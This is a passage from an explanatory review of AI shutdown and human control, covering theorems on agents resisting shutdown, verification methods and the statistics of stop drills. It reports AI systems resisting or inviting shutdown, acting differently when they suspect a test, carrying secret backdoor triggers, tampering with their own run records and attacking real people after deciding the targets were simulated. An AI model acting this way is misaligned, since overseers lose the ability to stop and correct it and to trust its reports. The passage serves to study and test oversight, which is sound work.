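Elliott Thornley's work suggests that ordinary goals make such special designs necessary. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports three theorems by Thornley, which show that agents whose preferences meet seemingly modest conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even to their own detriment. The article also cites Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), who hold that the utility at stake in evading shutdown should be infinitely larger than the utility of any task. Nayebi's finite weights are enough only because the task's value has a known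 limit.

Researchers also disagree about what a well-behaved AI may do before anyone asks it to stop. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a weaker definition than Carey and Everitt's. It allows an AI to temporarily resist shutdown or improperly influence the decision, provided the AI shuts down later. Thornley's version forbids an AI from trying to prevent *or* cause a press of the button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing stop requests, because an AI whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. Carey and Everitt's conditions also allow this, since they never penalise an unnecessary request. But their guarantee doesn't rule out an AI that constantly asks people to stop it, which would be of little use.

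It is also unclear whether ordinary training produces corrigible systems. Paul Christiano argues that it could, because training can reward deference and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown, and a mostly corrigible system would help correct its remaining faults. Clark discusses this argument and finds no result that settles the question.

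## How can the condition be checked in a world model and in a running system?

Ordinary training may not produce an obedient system, so someone has to check each one. A developer can use a model to calculate what would happen if the human made a different decision, or can change the decision in the running system and observe the result. The calculation can cover situations that have never occurred, provided the model describes them correctly. The test shows how the real system behaves, but only in the situations the tester thinks to try.

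### The guaranteed-safe AI proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of methods for doing the calculation. A "guaranteed safe" system comes with a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm, which depends on three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings;
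- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

They rank the options for each component by how much safety it would provide. On the scale for specifications, one that encodes everything people might want is at level 7, the highest, and a hand-written one that covers a single limited property is at level 3. The requirement that a stop decision ends the run is a limited property, so guaranteeing human control takes a much less demanding specification than guaranteeing good behaviour.

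The world model is the harder part, because the guarantee applies to reality only if the model is accurate. Suppose a verifier proves that the stop decision works throughout a run of 1,000 steps, and the world model has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues' calculation then gives a probability of at least 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, that the stop decision works throughout the run in reality.

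Critics may doubt that anyone can model the world well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But even if an accurate model is possible, a developer also needs people to be able to audit it, and they might not be able to.

Some guarantees need much less modelling. One example is hardware with a provable remote kill switch. The switch makes the human's decision a direct input to the function that determines the outcome, so the proof doesn't have to cover the AI's policy. However, it doesn't cover copies of the AI on other hardware.

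Dalrymple also directed Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In November 2025, ARIA (2025) announced that it would no longer invest in specialised AI systems to use the programme's tools, because frontier models had improved faster than expected. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* now aims for an open-source toolkit that lets fleets of AI agents produce formally verified artefacts. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports a later shift in the planned applications, from physical systems to cybersecurity. The shift makes sense because the rules of software are already written down, but making proofs easier to produce doesn't provide a world model of an operator, a company and an AI that influences both.

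### Checking a small model

Take the stop example and add one fact. In 20 per cent of contexts, the AI is writing to a database when the human decides (W = 1). As before, the stop mechanism fails in 10 per cent of contexts (F = 1), independently of W. The specification is

$$P(Y_{H=0}=0 \text{ and } Y_{H=1}=1) \geq 0.85,$$

so the run must end if the human decides to stop it and continue if the human decides to let it continue, in contexts with a total probability of at least 85 per cent. An AI that inverts instructions would fail.

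The verifier first fixes the AI's policy. Suppose the AI obeys unless it is writing to the database, in which case it carries on, so A = max(H, W). The verifier then lists the contexts and, for each one, solves the model with H = 0 and with H = 1 and compares the outcomes.

| W | F | Probability | Y under do(H=0) | Y under do(H=1) | Decision works? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
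| 0 | 1 | 0.08 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 0.18 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | No |

The total is 0.72, so the system fails. The verifier can also report the most probable context in which the system fails, where the AI is writing to the database and the stop mechanism works. If the developer changes the policy to plain obedience, the decision works in that context too, and the total rises to 0.90. No policy could do better without a more reliable stop mechanism.

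With n yes-or-no background factors, there are 2ⁿ contexts and twice as many solutions to compute. Twenty factors require about two million solutions, and fifty require more than two quadrillion. If the human makes ten stop-or-continue decisions in one run, each context needs 1,024 solutions instead of two. When the policy is a large neural network, computing each solution also requires running the network.

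Verifiers can save work in several ways. They need only one context in which the decision matters to show that it isn't idle, and a single counterexample to refute the claim that it matters in every context. Sampling 10,000 contexts at random would estimate the probability in the specification to within about a percentage point, but would probably miss a failure that occurs in one context in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend replacing neural networks with simpler abstractions and proving properties of components separately, though for human control someone still has to check the assembled model.

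### Why the check compares two runs

A verifier can check a rule such as "the AI never deletes the backup" by looking at one state at a time. But it can't tell whether a decision matters from a single state or from a log of past stops.

Computer scientists call a condition on several runs taken together a hyperproperty. Dalrymple and colleagues list hyperproperties and causal counterfactual queries among the things a specification can express but a reward function typically can't. This matters for training as well as checking, because a reward based only on what happened in each run can't distinguish an obedient AI from one that happens to stop at the right times.

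The two runs have to share the same context, including any random numbers the AI privately generates. If each run used its own random numbers, an AI that ignores the human could act differently in the two runs and so seem to respond to the human's decision.

One way to keep the context the same is to build a doubled model. It has two copies of every variable except the background factors, which both copies share, and H is set to 0 in one copy and 1 in the other. Each state of the doubled model contains both outcomes, so ordinary verification tools can check whether they differ. But a model with 1,000 possible states becomes one with up to a million.

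### What the world model has to include

The model needs a variable for each human decision under test and must specify the values the check may set it to. Benthall and Lujan make such limits explicit in their equations, so the consumer in their example can't spend more than the money available. A stop decision may also have limits, since an operator can't use a locked console.

A specification can be misleading if the AI can change these limits. Suppose the AI locks the console, so that "continue" is the only decision left. A test for dependence correctly shows that the human has no control, because there is no second decision to compare. But a rule requiring the run to end after every *available* stop decision is still satisfied, because no stop decision is available. The specification should therefore also require that a stop decision remains available.

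Other people's behaviour is hard to model accurately. Dalrymple et al. suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person, without probabilities, and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. A colleague might restart any run that stops, or leave it alone. In the two-run comparison, the colleague must follow the same rule in both runs but may act differently in each, because restarting a stopped run is one of the ways a human decision can fail. If the set includes a colleague who always restarts stopped runs, no AI can pass, so the developer has to decide which behaviours to plan for.

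Finally, the model's functions must remain correct when someone changes the decision. A simulator trained on ordinary records can predict those records well and still mispredict the effects of changing the decision. If operators have only stopped finished runs, the records contain no example of a stop in the middle of a task, which is the case we need to check. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many machine-learning methods are confidently wrong in new situations. They rank a black-box simulator at level 1 and causal models fully audited by experts at level 3. They also want the model's assumptions monitored during use. In their self-driving car example, runtime monitors check whether those assumptions hold, and the car takes backup action if they don't.

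### Stop drills

Testing the running system does not require a complete world model. In a stop drill, a computer sends a stop request through the operator's usual channel at a random moment in a randomly chosen run, and someone records whether everything has stopped by a deadline. Because the timing is random, the success rate estimates $P(Y=0 \mid do(H=0))$ for the kinds of run used in the drills.

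Stop drills at random moments are enough to look for failures of obedience. Estimating the average effect also requires a comparison group of equally random moments at which the run is left alone, since some runs would have ended by the deadline anyway. If 95 per cent of runs end in the stop group and 10 per cent in the comparison group, the average effect is 0.85. The share of contexts in which the stop decision determines whether the run ends by the deadline is then between 85 and 90 per cent. The drills can't narrow that range, because each run shows only one of its two possible outcomes. In a simulation, a tester can see both by restoring a saved state and replaying it with the other decision and the same random seed, but this can't be done with customers or outside websites.

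Records of ordinary stop decisions are cheaper but can mislead when the human and the AI react to the same facts. Suppose 10 per cent of runs are critical. The AI obeys 99 per cent of stop requests in routine runs and only half of those in critical ones. Operators are reluctant to interrupt critical work, so they stop 10 per cent of routine runs but 1 per cent of critical runs. The success rate in the records is

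$$\frac{0.09 \times 0.99 + 0.001 \times 0.5}{0.091} \approx 0.985,$$

whereas random drills across all runs would give 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.941. If the records show which runs were critical, an analyst can calculate the two success rates separately and reweight them. If the AI recognises critical runs by some sign that nobody recorded, the analyst can't make this correction, but the drills still give the right average.

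### How many drills are enough

If each drill fails independently with probability p, the chance that 300 drills all succeed is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 0.01 this is 0.049. So 300 successes in a row rule out failure rates above about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. One failure among the 300 raises this limit to about 1.6 per cent.

After n drills without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to one in a million takes about three million such drills. Obedience in Carey and Everitt's sense requires a failure rate of exactly zero, which a single failure can refute but no number of successful drills can prove.

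Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would still have a 37 per cent chance of driving that far without a failure. Reaching 95 per cent confidence would take three million miles without a failure. They add that even this conclusion could stop holding if human drivers grew used to the cars and drove more aggressively around them.

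The limit on the failure rate can be much higher for critical runs than for all runs. If a tenth of runs are critical, 300 random drills will include about 30 critical runs, and success in all 30 only limits the failure rate in critical runs to about 9.5 per cent. A developer can hold more drills in critical runs, but this interrupts important work. Random drills are also useless against a deliberate backdoor that makes the AI disobey only after a secret phrase. Dalrymple and colleagues cite research showing that such triggers can be cryptographically hard to detect.

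### When a model suspects a test

The arithmetic depends on the AI treating a drill like a real stop request. If it behaves well only when it suspects a test, the drills don't measure how it would respond to a real request. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than AISI anticipated.

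According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the findings, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs of one test before release. Considering the possibility isn't the same as acting on it, but suppose an AI recognised 96 per cent of drills, obeyed in all of those, and treated the rest as real. Three hundred clean drills would then put an upper limit of about 25 per cent (1 per cent divided by 0.04) on its failure rate for real requests, instead of 1 per cent. An AI that ignored one real request in ten would have a 30 per cent chance of passing all 300.

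Whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test seems to depend on the model and on what it thinks the test is for. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation and telling it an incorrect one changed its success rate substantially in opposite directions. By contrast, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that one line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 per cent. Cheating by the previous version fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment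 took a couple of days and used one artificial environment, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in simulations and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. An AI that reasons this way might ignore a stop drill because nothing seems to be at stake, so drills could underestimate its obedience as well as overestimate it.

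A drill needs a model that behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested, a property that cheema (2026) calls evaluation invariance in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic's audit linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 per cent of transcripts, but cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how the awareness changed those choices. Older evidence is of limited help. Uuk and colleagues judged situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, "weakly implausible", but only for systems available up to mid-2025. None of the 19 studies they reviewed had high external validity, so good behaviour in those tests wouldn't have been strong evidence about real use.

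Testers can try to make tests more realistic, and AISI has built a tool that simulates deployment environments for this purpose. Stop drills have an advantage over most safety tests because they needn't simulate anything. A random stop request in a live system is a real request, and it ends the run. The AI could still guess that a request was a drill if drills happened only in unimportant runs or never followed a mistake. A harder problem is that people most need to stop an AI when it is already doing something wrong, and random drills in a well-behaved system will rarely happen at such a moment.

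### Measuring the outcome

A drill also needs a trustworthy record of whether the system stopped. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argues that developers should treat an agent's transcripts, reasoning and other outputs as untrusted, and protect the systems that record them as security-critical infrastructure. Rein thinks current systems are still relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. But 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents have tried to tamper with their own run records, though METR found no evidence that any had altered its reasoning. A tester should therefore score a drill using records the AI can't edit, such as the cloud provider's list of running processes, and check for copies of the system as well as the original.

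Whether the human had control can also depend on the deadline. Rein links to an OpenAI report of an agent that used an internet addressing system to reach an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run was not killed until 2.5 hours after that. The human had control over whether the run ever ended, but whether they had control over it ending within the hour depends on when the reviewer decided to stop it. The developer would have to record that time separately from when the review began.

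### How much human decisions change in practice

Drills measure the effect of a stop decision once someone makes it. The effect of having a human make the decision can be much smaller. In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, refusing a command always prevented it from running, so the effect of a refusal was 100 percentage points. But the testers refused so few that having a person decide reduced the share of these commands that ran by only 13.6 points, compared with approving everything automatically.

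That experiment and Yan's comparison of ways to supervise an agent both measured whether actions went ahead in artificial tasks, not how much harm human decisions prevent in real work. There is little direct evidence on the latter for current AI systems. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely and less severe, but they offer a framework and don't estimate how much oversight reduces harm.

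A hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in brain scans could estimate the effect of adding a radiologist by randomly assigning scans to the AI alone or to the AI with a radiologist who can overrule it. The difference in missed diagnoses would be the effect of the radiologist's whole decision rule, including when they rightly do nothing and when they overrule a correct result. If the AI alone misses a diagnosis in 2 per cent of scans and the radiologist halves that, the hospital would need about 2,300 scans in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It would also need an ethical way to test the AI without a radiologist, perhaps by using old scans whose correct diagnosis is already known.
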